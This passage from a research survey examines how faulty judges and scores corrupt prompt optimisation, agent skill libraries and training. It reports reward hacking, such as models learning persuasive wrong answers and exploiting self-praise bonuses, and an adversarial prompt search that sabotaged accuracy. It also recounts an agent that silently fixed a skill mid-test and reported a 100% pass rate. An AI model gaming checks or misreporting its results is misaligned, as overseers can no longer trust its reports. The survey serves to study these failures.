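Human review of important deletions might fill some of these gaps and would require negligible computation. In the one run with full records, testing used about 45 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), while diagnosing, drafting and grading used about 15,000.

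### The same faulty score through prompts, selection and weights

*Optimizing the Score* compares three ways to raise a score: editing a prompt, choosing among several outputs and training the model's weights. It is a theoretical paper with no new tests of language models. Its main example has five possible outputs and two faulty scores.

| Output | Usual probability | True quality | Score A | Score B |
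|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Score A overrates two rare outputs, d and e. Score B overrates a, the most common. Before any optimisation, average quality is 0.31.

Simple formulas represent the three methods. Training can move probability freely between outputs but incurs a penalty for moving far from the original model. Selection keeps the highest-scoring of up to 4,096 samples. Prompt editing can shift probability only along one fixed pattern, towards e or a, and only up to a set limit. The next table gives the resulting average true quality. The paper reports most of these values, and the rest follow from its formulas.

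| Method | Score A, at its best | Score A, strongest setting | Score B, strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Selection | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompt editing | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

Under score A, all three methods first find the good output c. Training and selection then move towards the overrated rare outputs, so quality rises and then falls, as is typical of overoptimisation. Prompt editing looks safer only because of its limit, and raising that limit from 2 to 3 would lower its final quality to 0.52. Under score B, the limit gives almost no protection because the bad output is already common and a small shift can make it dominate.

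The harm depends on which outputs the score overrates and how easily each method can reach them, so the example gives no reason to rank one method as safest in general. Because Wahi chose the numbers to illustrate this point, they don't show how often either situation occurs with real models.

The paper also gives a limit that applies to all three methods. If the evaluator's errors lie within a range of width M, optimisation can increase the average overrating by at most

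M × √(d/2)

where d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new outputs and the original ones. A developer can use this limit only by controlling how far the outputs change. Counting edits to a prompt does not do that, because a small edit can have a large effect.

Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to look for harmless-looking prompts that lowered accuracy. Adding a few facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to the prompt cut GPT-5 mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%. Most responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of an answer. Running the new prompt on problems with known answers would stop a change like this, though a cap on the number of edits might not.

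The three methods also differ in how long a mistake lasts and how easily people can find it. A bad selection affects one answer, while a bad prompt affects every answer until someone changes it. People can read a prompt and restore an earlier version, but a fault in the weights also persists and is much harder to find by inspection. Many systems combine the methods, so a prompt can make a bad output more common, selection can then favour it, and training on the selected outputs can build it into the weights. Wahi therefore recommends testing the combined system even if each part has passed its own tests.

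## Agent skills: lessons kept or discarded on a judge's word

A *skill* is a short document that tells an AI agent how to do a particular kind of task. It may list steps, commands and common mistakes, and the agent loads it when it seems relevant. People write many skills, but agents can also write them from feedback on earlier attempts. Unlike a prompt optimiser, which keeps one set of instructions and can test all of it on every case, a skill library may hold dozens of documents that each apply to only some tasks. A mistaken lesson can therefore mislead many later runs while barely changing the average score.

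Nous Research's Hermes Agent, according to its documentation, saves a skill whenever it solves a new kind of problem, archives skills that have long gone unused, and periodically has a model review the library. Archiving unused skills is a weak check on quality, because a bad skill that appears to fit many tasks will stay in use.

### How a bad lesson gathers support

*Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) examines SkillOpt, a method that repeatedly edits one skill document. An early version of the document contained an instruction to create a summary file when the task required one. A later edit extended the instruction to every task. Success rose by 5 percentage points on the training tasks and fell by 5 on new ones.

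Programs checked the output files in that study, so the harm was visible. If the runs had instead been scored by a judge that tended to rate work more highly when it came with a summary, agents with the skill would have added the summary file and won the judge's approval. The library would then have recorded another success for the skill, so the bad lesson would have generated evidence for keeping it.

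An agent can also hide a fault in a skill by repairing it during the test. *AEVAL* (2026) describes a run that failed because a configuration entry was missing. The agent quietly corrected the skill, ran it again, and gave it a 100% pass rate, using checks it had written after seeing the corrected output. A fair test would measure whether the unmodified skill works on the first attempt.

If a system never removes skills, the useful ones become harder to find. In *Library Drift*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues attribute stagnating performance to this unchecked growth. The same group tested a removal rule in *Ratchet* (2026, later retitled *How Reliable Must an LLM Judge Be to Retire a Skill?*), where Claude Opus 4.7 managed its own skill library for programming tasks. The model picks at most one skill for a task and writes a program, which a test suite grades. A critic, also Claude, names the kind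 of mistake behind each failure. When three failures share a pattern, the model writes a skill to prevent it. A curator removes skills with poor records and keeps at most 50 in use.

Over 100 rounds, the pass rate on 40 held-out tasks rose from 26% to 58%, but barely changed in runs without skills. The critic could misdescribe a failure, but it could not cause a failure to be counted as a success, because the test suite determined whether an attempt passed. Many tasks have no test suite, so a judge has to take its place.

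### A judge that has to solve the task

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a reference-free judge can tell whether an answer is right. The paper argues that a judge without the correct answer must work out its own and compare it with the candidate answer. Its model makes three assumptions.

1. The judge reaches its own answer independently of the candidate's, and is right with probability c, its *competence*.
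2. When the judge is wrong, it is equally likely to reach any of the other k − 1 possible answers.
3. The judge approves a candidate only if it matches the judge's own answer.

A right candidate therefore gains approval with probability c. A wrong candidate gains it only if the judge happens to make the same mistake, which has probability (1 − c)/(k − 1). The chance that the judge scores a right answer above a wrong one, counting ties as half, is

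1/2 + (ck − 1)/(2(k − 1))

With four possible answers, this chance is 0.60 at a competence of 0.4 and 0.50 at a competence of 0.25, because at 0.25 the judge is only guessing.

The second assumption is optimistic when the judge and the agent tend to make the same mistakes. Let ρ be the chance that the judge reaches the agent's answer when that answer is wrong. The formula becomes

(1 + c − ρ)/2

A judge with a competence of 0.4 and evenly spread errors would give the same wrong answer as the agent 20% of the time. If that rises to 40%, the judge still solves as many problems, but its chance of ranking the correct answer above the agent's wrong one falls from 0.60 to 0.50. Shared errors are a particular risk for self-written skills because the same model often writes the lesson, follows it and judges the result.

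The model underestimates a judge's accuracy when checking is easier than solving. A rubric or source document gives the judge additional information, and the judge can find some errors by quickly checking the units, a boundary condition or one step of a proof. The model also does not apply to essays or designs, which have no single right answer.

### What judges could detect

Chen, Wei and colleagues tested the formula by recording judges' scores during real SkillOpt runs that still used known answers to decide which edits to keep. They measured each judge's competence separately, as the share of questions it solved on its own. Noise and shared mistakes can only weaken a judge, so the formula should give an upper limit.

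| Task | Judge | Competence | Formula's limit | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics, five options | Claude Sonnet | 27% | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Factual questions, free text | Claude Sonnet | 57% | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Factual questions, free text | Claude Haiku | 63% | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Graduate science, four options | Claude Sonnet | 63% | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Graduate science, four options | Claude Haiku | 54% | 0.69 | 0.79 |

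The values for mathematics and factual questions compare right and wrong answers to the same question. Without this restriction, a judge that could only recognise easy questions, and never read the answers, would still tend to score right answers higher. On factual questions, Sonnet's value was 0.86 before the researchers removed this effect. They could not remove it for the science questions, which may explain why Haiku exceeded the limit there. Haiku may also have been better at judging answers than at solving the questions, because a candidate's reasoning can help a judge find the answer.

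Four judges from other developers showed a similar contrast, with values from 0.67 to 0.80 on factual questions and from 0.31 to 0.57 on mathematics. The lowest values are well below chance, so those judges were more likely to approve wrong answers than right ones, which would fit a high rate of shared mistakes. On the science questions, one judge solved 42%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, yet scored only 0.47. Under the model, competence above the guessing rate is necessary but not sufficient.

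For free-text answers, the requirement excludes almost no judges. The number of possible answers is practically unlimited, so the guessing rate is close to zero and any judge that can solve a few questions passes. A developer therefore has to measure how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones.

Published accuracy is a poor substitute for that measurement. Sonnet scored 84% on the science questions when answers it didn't finish within its output limit were excluded, and 63% when they counted as wrong. It scored 55% on similar questions from a newer test, which it was less likely to have seen in training.

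### Judges in control of the gate

Chen, Wei and colleagues then let judges decide which skill edits to keep. A judge passed their screen if its measured value was reliably above 0.50. The next table compares the judges with a gate that used the known answers and one that decided at random.

| Task | Gate | Final score | Harmful edits accepted | Good edits rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Known answers | 0.91 | 0% | 0% |
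| Factual questions | Judge that passed | 0.83 | 0% | 44% |
| Factual questions | Judge that failed | 0.84 | 33% | 33% |
| Factual questions | Random | 0.88 | 33% | 50% |
| Mathematics | Known answers | 0.36 | 0% | 0% |
| Mathematics | Judge that failed | 0.24 | 50% | 50% |
| Mathematics | Random | 0.35 | 25% | 25% |

The judge that passed the screen never accepted an edit that lowered the true score, but it rejected many that would have raised it. Both judges that failed the screen accepted harmful edits. On mathematics, the judge that failed did worse than deciding at random in both of its runs.

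The screen did not predict final scores on factual questions. The judge that passed the screen scored slightly lower than the one that failed it, and both scored lower than the random gate. Each condition had only two or three runs, so small differences in the final scores mean little. For a library that agents will use for a long time, rejecting some good lessons is probably safer than storing harmful ones, because a later round can propose a good lesson again.

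### How lenient a judge can be before bad skills stay

A gate will let some bad skills in, so the library also depends on removing them later. In *Ratchet*, the curator looks at a skill once it has at least 100 recorded uses. It calculates

(successes − failures) / uses

and removes the skill if the result is −0.10 or lower, which means a success rate of 45% or less.

If a judge decides what counts as a success, false acceptances raise this rate. Suppose runs with a skill truly succeed at rate p, and the judge passes every success and a share f of the failures. The recorded success rate is then p + (1 − p)f. The table shows how high f can go before the curator stops removing the skill.

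| True success rate with the skill | Highest false-acceptance rate at which the curator still removes it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 45% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 30% | 21% |
| 40% | 8% |

More data cannot correct this error. If the judge passes a quarter of failures, a skill that succeeds 30% of the time has a recorded success rate of 47.5%, whether after 100 uses or 10,000. Errors in both directions do less damage. If the judge passes a quarter of failures but also fails a quarter of successes, the recorded rate is 40% and the curator still removes the skill.

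Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast in *The Blind Curator*. They corrupted the verdicts of a fixed scoring program by known amounts, mainly on a report-writing task, with a further check on code generation. Symmetric noise did not impair the removal of lessons, but false acceptances stopped it beyond a sharp threshold. This happened in both domains and at different failure rates. Only evaluators with almost no false acceptances were safe.

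Average output quality often held steady even after removal had stopped, so a developer watching that average would have seen no problem. Quality fell only where false acceptances also left the system with too few recorded failures to write new skills from. The number of skills leaving the library can also be misleading, because a full library drops its lowest-ranked skill whenever it adds a new one. *The Blind Curator* separates these evictions from removals for poor performance.

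Its proposed safeguard is to plant known defects in outputs before deployment and count how many the judge passes. The sample has to be fairly large. If a judge passes 10 of 50 planted defects, its true false-acceptance rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%. The limit for a skill that succeeds 30% of the time falls within that range, so the test wouldn't show whether the judge meets it. Planted defects may also be easier to notice than natural ones.

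Some judges may be accurate enough to decide which skills to keep. *EvoSpatial* (2026), a system whose agents build skills for spatial reasoning, compared its judge's decisions with people's. The judge agreed with them on 84% of cases involving skills and accepted 9% of unsupported uses of a skill. If 9% of the failures in *Ratchet*'s rule were likewise accepted as successes, the curator would remove a skill that succeeds 30% of the time but narrowly keep one that succeeds 40%.

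Giving the judge its own skill, in the form of written guidance, can reduce false acceptances, but only if the guidance is good. In *SkillTV-Bench* (2026), a judge reviewed up to ten attempts at a task, and the system picked one at random from those the judge had passed. The chosen attempt succeeded 33.9% of the time when the judge had no guidance, 30.4% with the first version of the guidance and 45.5% with the fourth.

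In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose improving the evaluator along with the skills. Their system combines small detectors for particular faults, tunes them to agree with ten reference items, and then checks the result against items held out from tuning. Ten items are very few for tuning, since each one moves the agreement rate by ten percentage points, so much of the evidence that the evaluator works has to come from the held-out check.

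### A success rate is not a benefit

*Ratchet* includes a proof that, with the default settings, a model using its skill library will on average perform at most 35 percentage points worse than the same model without skills. The proof assumes that the curator's figure is an unbiased estimate of how much a skill changes the pass rate. But that figure depends only on runs with the skill, so the assumption fails even when every test result is correct.

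If the model passes 90% of tasks without a skill and 50% with it, the curator's figure is 0 and the skill stays, even though it lowers the pass rate by 40 percentage points. On harder tasks, the rule can remove skills that help. If a skill raises the pass rate from 26% to 40%, the figure is −0.20 and the curator removes it.

This may explain one of the paper's more surprising results. A stricter curator, which removed any skill with a success rate of 50% or less after 20 uses, eliminated the library's entire benefit. Zhang, Cui and colleagues attribute this to unlucky early results. But the model passed only about a quarter of these tasks unaided, so a skill could help a great deal and still fall short of 50%.

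Comparing runs with and without the skill on the same tasks avoids this problem, and it also gives some protection against a lenient judge. If the judge passes a share f of failures and fails a share g of successes, the measured difference is

(1 − f − g) × (true difference)

The measured difference is smaller than the true one but has the same sign, as long as f and g add up to less than 1. If the judge passes every success and a quarter of failures, a skill that lowers success from 50% to 30% appears to lower it from 62.5% to 47.5%, so a curator could still see the harm.

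The protection disappears if the skill itself makes failures look better to the judge. If the judge passes 25% of failures without the skill but 60% with it, the harmful skill appears to raise success from 62.5% to 72%. The rule about summary files could have this effect if the judge tends to pass work that includes a summary.

### Skills learned from noisy verdicts

In *Hypothesis-Driven Skill Optimization for LLM Agents*, Shang and Yang (2026) used paired comparisons to decide which skills to keep for agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. For each proposed skill, a model had to write down which behaviour the skill should change and what evidence would count against it. The system then ran the same tasks with and without the skill, in three stages of increasing size. The last stage had 32 tasks of the kind the skill was meant for and 12 others to check for side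 effects.

To test the effect of bad feedback, Shang and Yang randomly reversed 20% of the success and failure labels during this process. They used correct labels for the final evaluation. Qwen3-8B succeeded on 40.5% of tasks without skills, 47.4% with skills learned from clean labels and 47.6% with skills learned from the noisy ones.

The method seems to tolerate random noise well, as the paired calculation predicts. Reversing 20% of labels shrinks a measured difference to 60% of its true size but does not change its direction. The result is little evidence that the method would tolerate a biased judge, whose errors would favour some kinds of output over others. The model that proposed the skills had also been told that its feedback might be noisy.

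The skills may not account for the whole gain in the noisy condition. The process kept only one narrow skill, for cleaning objects at a sink, and the agent opened it in 28 of 420 evaluation runs. Even if all 28 had changed from failure to success, the gain would have been 6.7 points, less than the actual 7.1. The agent also saw short summaries of skills it did not open, which could have helped, and some of the difference could be chance.

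### When a skill makes no difference

When a paired comparison shows that a skill has no effect, the difference in scores alone doesn't show why. The model may already know what the skill teaches, in which case removing it is harmless, or it may fail both with and without the skill, in which case the skill needs repair. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gain*, examined a published rule that removes a skill when the two scores differ by less than 0.10. With one test task per skill, the rule removed more than half of the skills that needed repair for each of four models.

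A coarse score can hide a skill's benefit. A model wrote one new test task and a grading rubric for each skill in the SkillsBench benchmark. The rule for deciding which skills to keep counted a run as a success only if it met every item on the rubric. The rule removed 31 skills, but for 28 of them no run had met every item, so the scores with and without the skill were both zero. Runs without these skills met about 56% of the relevant items, and runs with them met more.

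Wang, Yao and colleagues recommend removing a skill only if the model scores at least 0.8 without it and another model benefits from it on the same task. The second condition guards against tasks that are too easy to test the skill. Deleting the skills chosen by either rule had no detectable effect on benchmark performance, so it is still uncertain how much harm the wrong removals do in practice.

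They also measured how repeatable these decisions are. Two judges reached the same verdict on 91.4% of runs, but verdicts from two different tasks for the same skill agreed much less often, with a kappa of 0.42. They estimate that with three runs per skill, running three tasks once each would misclassify 11.4% of skills, compared with 16.1% for running one task three times. A developer who wants to remove skills reliably should therefore vary the tasks before repeating any of them.

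### Rewriting without any feedback

Developers also ask models to shorten, update or adapt skills without testing the result. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects expert-written skills. Six models each rewrote the skills 30 times, with instructions to find problems and make improvements. Each model then used its own rewritten skills, and programs checked its work.

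On SkillsBench, the first rewrite of the skills lowered the average pass rate by 7.1 points, and after 30 rewrites every model did worse than with the original skills. On a test of logical reasoning, the rewritten skills gave no improvement over having no skills. On a test of medical calculations, the score was slightly lower with the rewritten skills (78.7%) than with none (81.1%).

To find out what the rewrites had removed, Guo and colleagues asked each model to write ten versions of a skill from a one-sentence description of its topic, without seeing the expert's version. They then split the expert's skill into items such as steps, commands and warnings. An item that appeared in all ten of the model's versions had an 84.2% chance of surviving 30 rewrites, compared with 23.1% for an item that appeared in none. The rewrites therefore tended to remove the expert's knowledge that the models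 would not have supplied themselves.

The researchers then put lost items back. The table gives average pass rates in percent. "Unfamiliar" items are those that appeared in none of the model's ten versions.

| Benchmark | Original skill | After 30 rewrites | Other lost items restored | Unfamiliar items restored | All restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 40.2 | 25.7 | 30.1 | 34.5 | 35.8 |
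| Logical reasoning | 86.2 | 71.4 | 75.0 | 80.4 | 80.6 |
| Medical calculations | 89.7 | 78.7 | 80.0 | 83.1 | 84.4 |

Restoring the unfamiliar items produced most of the recovery on every benchmark. Restoring everything added little more, so the amount of restored text is unlikely to be the main reason.

These rewrites involved no judge, but a reference-free judge built on the same model might not have prevented the loss. If the model lacks the information that explains why an expert's command or exception matters, the judge has little basis for flagging its removal. Leaving the text unchanged is safer. When Guo and colleagues marked the unfamiliar items in the original skills and told the agent to follow them exactly, the pass rate on SkillsBench rose by 4.8 points on average.

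### Can a judge tell which skills work?

A judge can be useful for comparing finished skills. Piao and colleagues had a judge score skills, without seeing any runs, for qualities such as generality, robustness, and clear limits on when each rule applies. In 108 of 126 pairs of skills (86%), the skill that the judge scored higher also did better on new tasks.

That figure may slightly overstate the judge's reliability. The number of pairs matches comparing seven skills with one another on each of six benchmarks, which would include the paper's new method, the winner on every benchmark. If the judge ranked that method first each time, agreement on the other pairs was 80%, which is still good.

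The judge was poor at predicting the effect of a single edit. It correctly rated the edit that required a summary file for every task as harmful, but it also rated as harmful an earlier edit that added general checks and raised success on new tasks by 10 points. Finished skills from different methods can differ in many ways, while one edit may change a single line, so the judge's errors are larger relative to the difference it has to detect.

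Testing a skill by running tasks still leaves this risk if the same tasks guide the edits. Of 21 skills that improved results on their training tasks, only 5 kept the full improvement on new tasks, 13 kept part of it and 3 kept none. Piao and colleagues' own method stores only general guidance on how to write skills. It writes a new skill for each task and discards it afterwards, so a detail from one task cannot become a rule for the next. It keeps an edit to the guidance only if the edit fixes more than twice as many validation tasks as it breaks. The method beat the best existing one by 4.3 to 22.5 points, though it could also check its output and retry once, which the others could not.

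## Training: models taught with flawed critiques and verdicts

An evaluator's mistakes can enter a model's weights when a developer trains the model to imitate revisions that followed the evaluator's critiques, or uses the evaluator's verdicts to decide which outputs training makes more likely. A habit learned in training can appear in any later output, whereas a bad skill misleads only the agents that open it.

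### Revisions as training examples

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) is a well-known early example of the first route. An assistant trained only to be helpful answered prompts that invited harmful responses. It then used a written principle to criticise and revise each response. The developers fine-tuned the original model on the revised responses, training it further to produce text like them. People wrote the principles but did not label any outputs as harmful.

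The model could therefore learn any fault the revision didn't remove. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of responses using the principles, and its choices trained a preference model that supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. *Constitutional AI* warns that this kind of supervision automates decisions further and may obscure them.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of human feedback on a model's summaries. A GPT-3 model summarised Reddit posts, and annotators described the most important fault in each summary. The model then wrote five revisions and estimated how likely each was to have incorporated the feedback. The system kept the revision with the highest estimate. Human evaluators compared the revisions with the first summaries.

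| Revision | Preferred to the first summary | Fixed the most important fault |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| With feedback, chosen at random | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| With feedback, chosen by the scoring model | 69.1% | 57.4% |

Revision without feedback accounts for about half of the final advantage over an even split. Even the selected revisions left the most important fault in place 43% of the time, so a model trained on them would often learn from summaries that still had the main fault a person had pointed out.

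The revisions were still useful training data. After fine-tuning on 5,000 selected revisions, GPT-3 wrote summaries that evaluators preferred to human ones 31.3% of the time. Fine-tuning on human-written summaries gave 28.9%, although those summaries were better than the revisions. The revisions were closer to what GPT-3 would have written, which may have made them easier to imitate.

The scoring model was weak at choosing between revisions. In a separate test, evaluators preferred its choice to a random revision 56% of the time, but they preferred the longest revision 65% of the time, probably because longer summaries covered more of the post.

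*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) used an earlier version of the method, which chose the revision most similar to the feedback. With only 100 pieces of feedback, the trained model's summaries were as good as those written by Reddit users. In the later study, this selection rule did no better than chance. The researchers had written the earlier feedback themselves and often stated what the summary should include, while the later study's annotators wrote more varied feedback. A selection rule can therefore stop working when different people write the feedback.

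### Verdicts as rewards

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used the second route, with one model as both writer and judge. The model wrote several responses to a prompt and scored them. The system then paired higher-scoring responses with lower-scoring ones to form *preference pairs*. Training on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO) made the model more likely to produce the preferred response and less likely to produce the other. The updated model wrote and judged the next batch.

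After three rounds, Llama 2 70B outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo had roughly doubled, from 10% to 20%. The model had also become a better judge, so the loop did not simply repeat the mistakes of the model's first version.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports that such gains soon level off because training focuses on responses and neglects judging. It adds a step in which the model judges its own judgments. With this step, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 20.6% to 29.1% on Arena-Hard. Another language model picks the winner on both tests, so the results are better evidence that answers are preferred than that they are correct. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that existing self-rewarding methods did poorly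 in mathematics, where the difference between preferred and correct answers matters most.

### More convincing wrong answers

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested self-rewarding on grade-school mathematics, where known answers provide a held-out check. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each training question and judged them without seeing the correct one. DPO then trained it to prefer an answer it had accepted over one it had rejected.

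After two rounds, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. These figures and the later ones are averages over three runs.

A short derivation shows where the gap between the two comes from. Let a be the model's accuracy, f the judge's false-acceptance rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts) and r its false-rejection rate (the share of correct answers it rejects). The judge accepts a share a(1 − r) of all answers correctly and a share (1 − a)f wrongly. Its pass rate is the sum of the two, and subtracting the accuracy gives

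judge–truth gap = (1 − a)f − ar

The table checks this formula against Zhou's measurements.

| | Before training | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.209 | 0.202 |
| False-acceptance rate | 0.651 | 0.906 |
| False-rejection rate | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| Gap from the formula | 0.507 | 0.716 |
| Measured gap | 0.507 | 0.735 |

The last two gaps differ because the error rates after training come from the run with the least inflation, while the measured gap is the average of all three runs. Before training, the judge already accepted almost two-thirds of wrong answers, which accounts for more than two-thirds of the final gap, and training produced the rest.

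The rise came from changes in the answers, not a more lenient judge. On a smaller sample of 128 questions, Zhou used the original, untrained judge throughout, and its false-acceptance rate still rose from 0.65 to 0.89. The number of wrong answers hardly changed. The newly accepted wrong answers were shorter on average and neatly set out, but their arithmetic was wrong.

In a control, Zhou rewarded answers that matched the known ones and kept the rest of the procedure the same. The judge–truth gap moved by less than 0.01 and accuracy rose by 0.03. With the judge's verdicts as the reward, the pass rate rose by 0.14 in the same comparison and accuracy stayed flat. This is good evidence that the judge's verdicts caused the inflation. But accuracy rose so little even with perfect verdicts that the experiment could not have shown a large loss of learning.

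Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer in a fixed format with its reasoning suppressed, so that the judge would have many wrong answers to assess. Since f cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong. When the model was allowed to reason, accuracy started at 0.836 and the gap after training was only 0.086. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, but there were far fewer of them.

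The models were also small, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and the effect did not always appear. When Gemma 3 12B both answered and judged, its pass rate rose clearly in three of five runs and not at all in the other two.

### Other judges and panels

Judges from other families also accepted more of the trained model's wrong answers. The false-acceptance rate rose from 0.48 to 0.57 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.76 to 0.92 for Gemma 3 12B. For Qwen3-14B, a larger judge from the same family, it rose from 0.57 to 0.77. The model had therefore learned more than the quirks of its own judge.

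A panel of the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges, which passed an answer only if all three accepted it, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in the run with the least inflation, and 65% on average over three runs. Most of the failure in the 55% run came from how lenient each judge was on its own, since three independent judges with the same individual rates would have accepted 47%. A blind spot that the judges share, which Zhou gives as the cause, explains part of the failure.

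Shared errors mattered more for code. Three judges unanimously accepted only 16% of wrong programs, but that was 2.4 times the rate expected if their errors had been independent. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in training rewards, cites a similar result for stronger judges, in which nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

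When the panel was used as the training reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge that played no part in the training also rose, from 56% to 85%. A panel that is fairly strict with ordinary answers can accept many more wrong ones once a model trains against it.

### Answering before judging

Zhou next told the judge to solve each problem independently and reject the answer if it was uncertain. It still accepted 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers. Zhou then made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, and accepted the model's answer only if the two matched. The false-acceptance rate fell to 1.2%, although the judge could see the model's answer throughout. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, the rate was 3.5%.

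The 1.2% figure comes from the sample of 128 questions and represents about one wrong answer, but a larger test supports it. When the judge solved all 1,319 test questions without seeing the model's answers, the false-acceptance rate was again about 1%, and the judge accepted 97% of the correct answers.

The method works because the judge can solve 93% of these problems when it has enough room to work through them. A wrong answer then passes only if the judge makes the same mistake, as in the judge-as-solver model of agent skills. Zhou argues that in the ordinary setting, seeing a plausible answer anchors the judge to it.

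Anchoring may not explain the whole improvement. The ordinary judge had at most 256 tokens for its verdict. In a related experiment with the Gemma model, the judge that solved the problems itself had 2,048 tokens and reasoning switched on. The new procedure also replaced the judge's own decision with a strict match between two answers. A fairer test would give both judges the same token limit and reasoning setting, and change only the point at which they write their answers.

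The remedy also requires a judge that can do the task itself. When judges picked the best of 16 programs, answering the problem themselves first reduced the judge–truth gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong, doing so increased the gap from 0.588 to 0.637.

When the training reward came from a judge that solved the problems itself, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the trained model's accuracy stayed flat. The method needs answers that software can match exactly, so it does not carry over directly to essays or advice.

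### Random errors and errors a model can learn

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) offers a simple rule for when training on imperfect verdicts should help. It uses the same factor as the paired tests of skills, one minus the two error rates:

J = 1 − f − r

In theory, training improves the model if J is above zero and makes it worse if J is below zero. Experiments on programming tasks with random errors added to the verdicts fit this prediction.

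Other results that Gupta and Joshi review also suggest that models can tolerate many random errors. Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with reversed verdicts on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct verdicts. But tolerance varies, and Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of the verdicts were reversed, although J was still 0.4.

Zhou's judge had a J of 0.31 before training, so the rule predicts that accuracy would improve. It did not, and by the end of training J had fallen to 0.06. The rule assumes that the judge's error rates are fixed, but the model had learned to write the kind of wrong answer that the judge accepted. A positive J at the start is therefore little assurance of improvement if the model can learn what triggers the judge's mistakes.

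In a controlled test in Gupta and Joshi's review, a model trained with a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing a particular word ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for training with a correct checker. A similar flaw that worked only half the time did no such damage, because the model did not learn to exploit it.

False rejections are usually less dangerous than false acceptances because they withhold rewards from good answers without rewarding bad ones. They are common in mathematics, where a rule may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) keeps a fast rule as the main checker and has a small language model review the answers the rule rejects. Such a review can recover correct answers, but it can also accept wrong ones that the rule had caught.

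### Predicting which flaw a model will find

A flaw in a judge affects training only if the model produces something that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a measure called *exposure*:

exposure = (how often the model produces a pattern) × (how often the judge wrongly accepts it)

Suppose a judge wrongly accepts one pattern 90% of the time, but the model produces it only once in 10,000 answers. The judge wrongly accepts a second pattern 60% of the time, and the model produces it once in 100 answers. The second pattern will earn a reward about 67 times as often, so training is likely to reinforce it first.

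Lyu and colleagues ran 36 training experiments with seven judges. In 12 of the experiments, the model learned to exploit a flaw in the judge, and the first flaw it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. The judge's false-acceptance rate alone identified that flaw in 6 of the 12. General accuracy was a poor guide to safety. On hard questions, models exploited the more accurate of two related judges in all three runs, but the less accurate judge in only one run.

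All the exploitation occurred on hard questions. The training method compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same question, so one false acceptance has a large effect on the model if the honest attempts fail. It has less effect on an easy question, where many correct answers also earn the reward.

The experiments do not show how often such exploitation arises naturally. The original model produced any of the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so the researchers first trained it to produce them more often. Without that step, no exploitation appeared within 300 training steps. The measure predicts only the first flaw to spread, and in several runs another flaw later replaced it.

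### Training on rubrics

Many open-ended tasks have no answer key, so developers train models on a judge's rubric scores. This makes reward hacking hard to detect. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made it visible by adding a known bias to the reward. They started with an ordinary judge's score and added a bonus whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as self-praise or a certain tone. The model received only the combined reward, so the researchers could use the ordinary score to track quality.

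In one experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained with four kinds of bonus on each of two tasks, instruction following and health advice. In six of the eight runs, the total reward kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell. This began between steps 68 and 478, depending on the run, so a short trial run could have missed the divergence. In the other two runs, the model did not learn to exploit the bonus, perhaps because it rarely produced the rewarded feature.

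On a health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. The models that exploited a bonus also did worse on instruction following than the model trained without one, but their scores on a general chat test, which a different judge graded, did not consistently fall.

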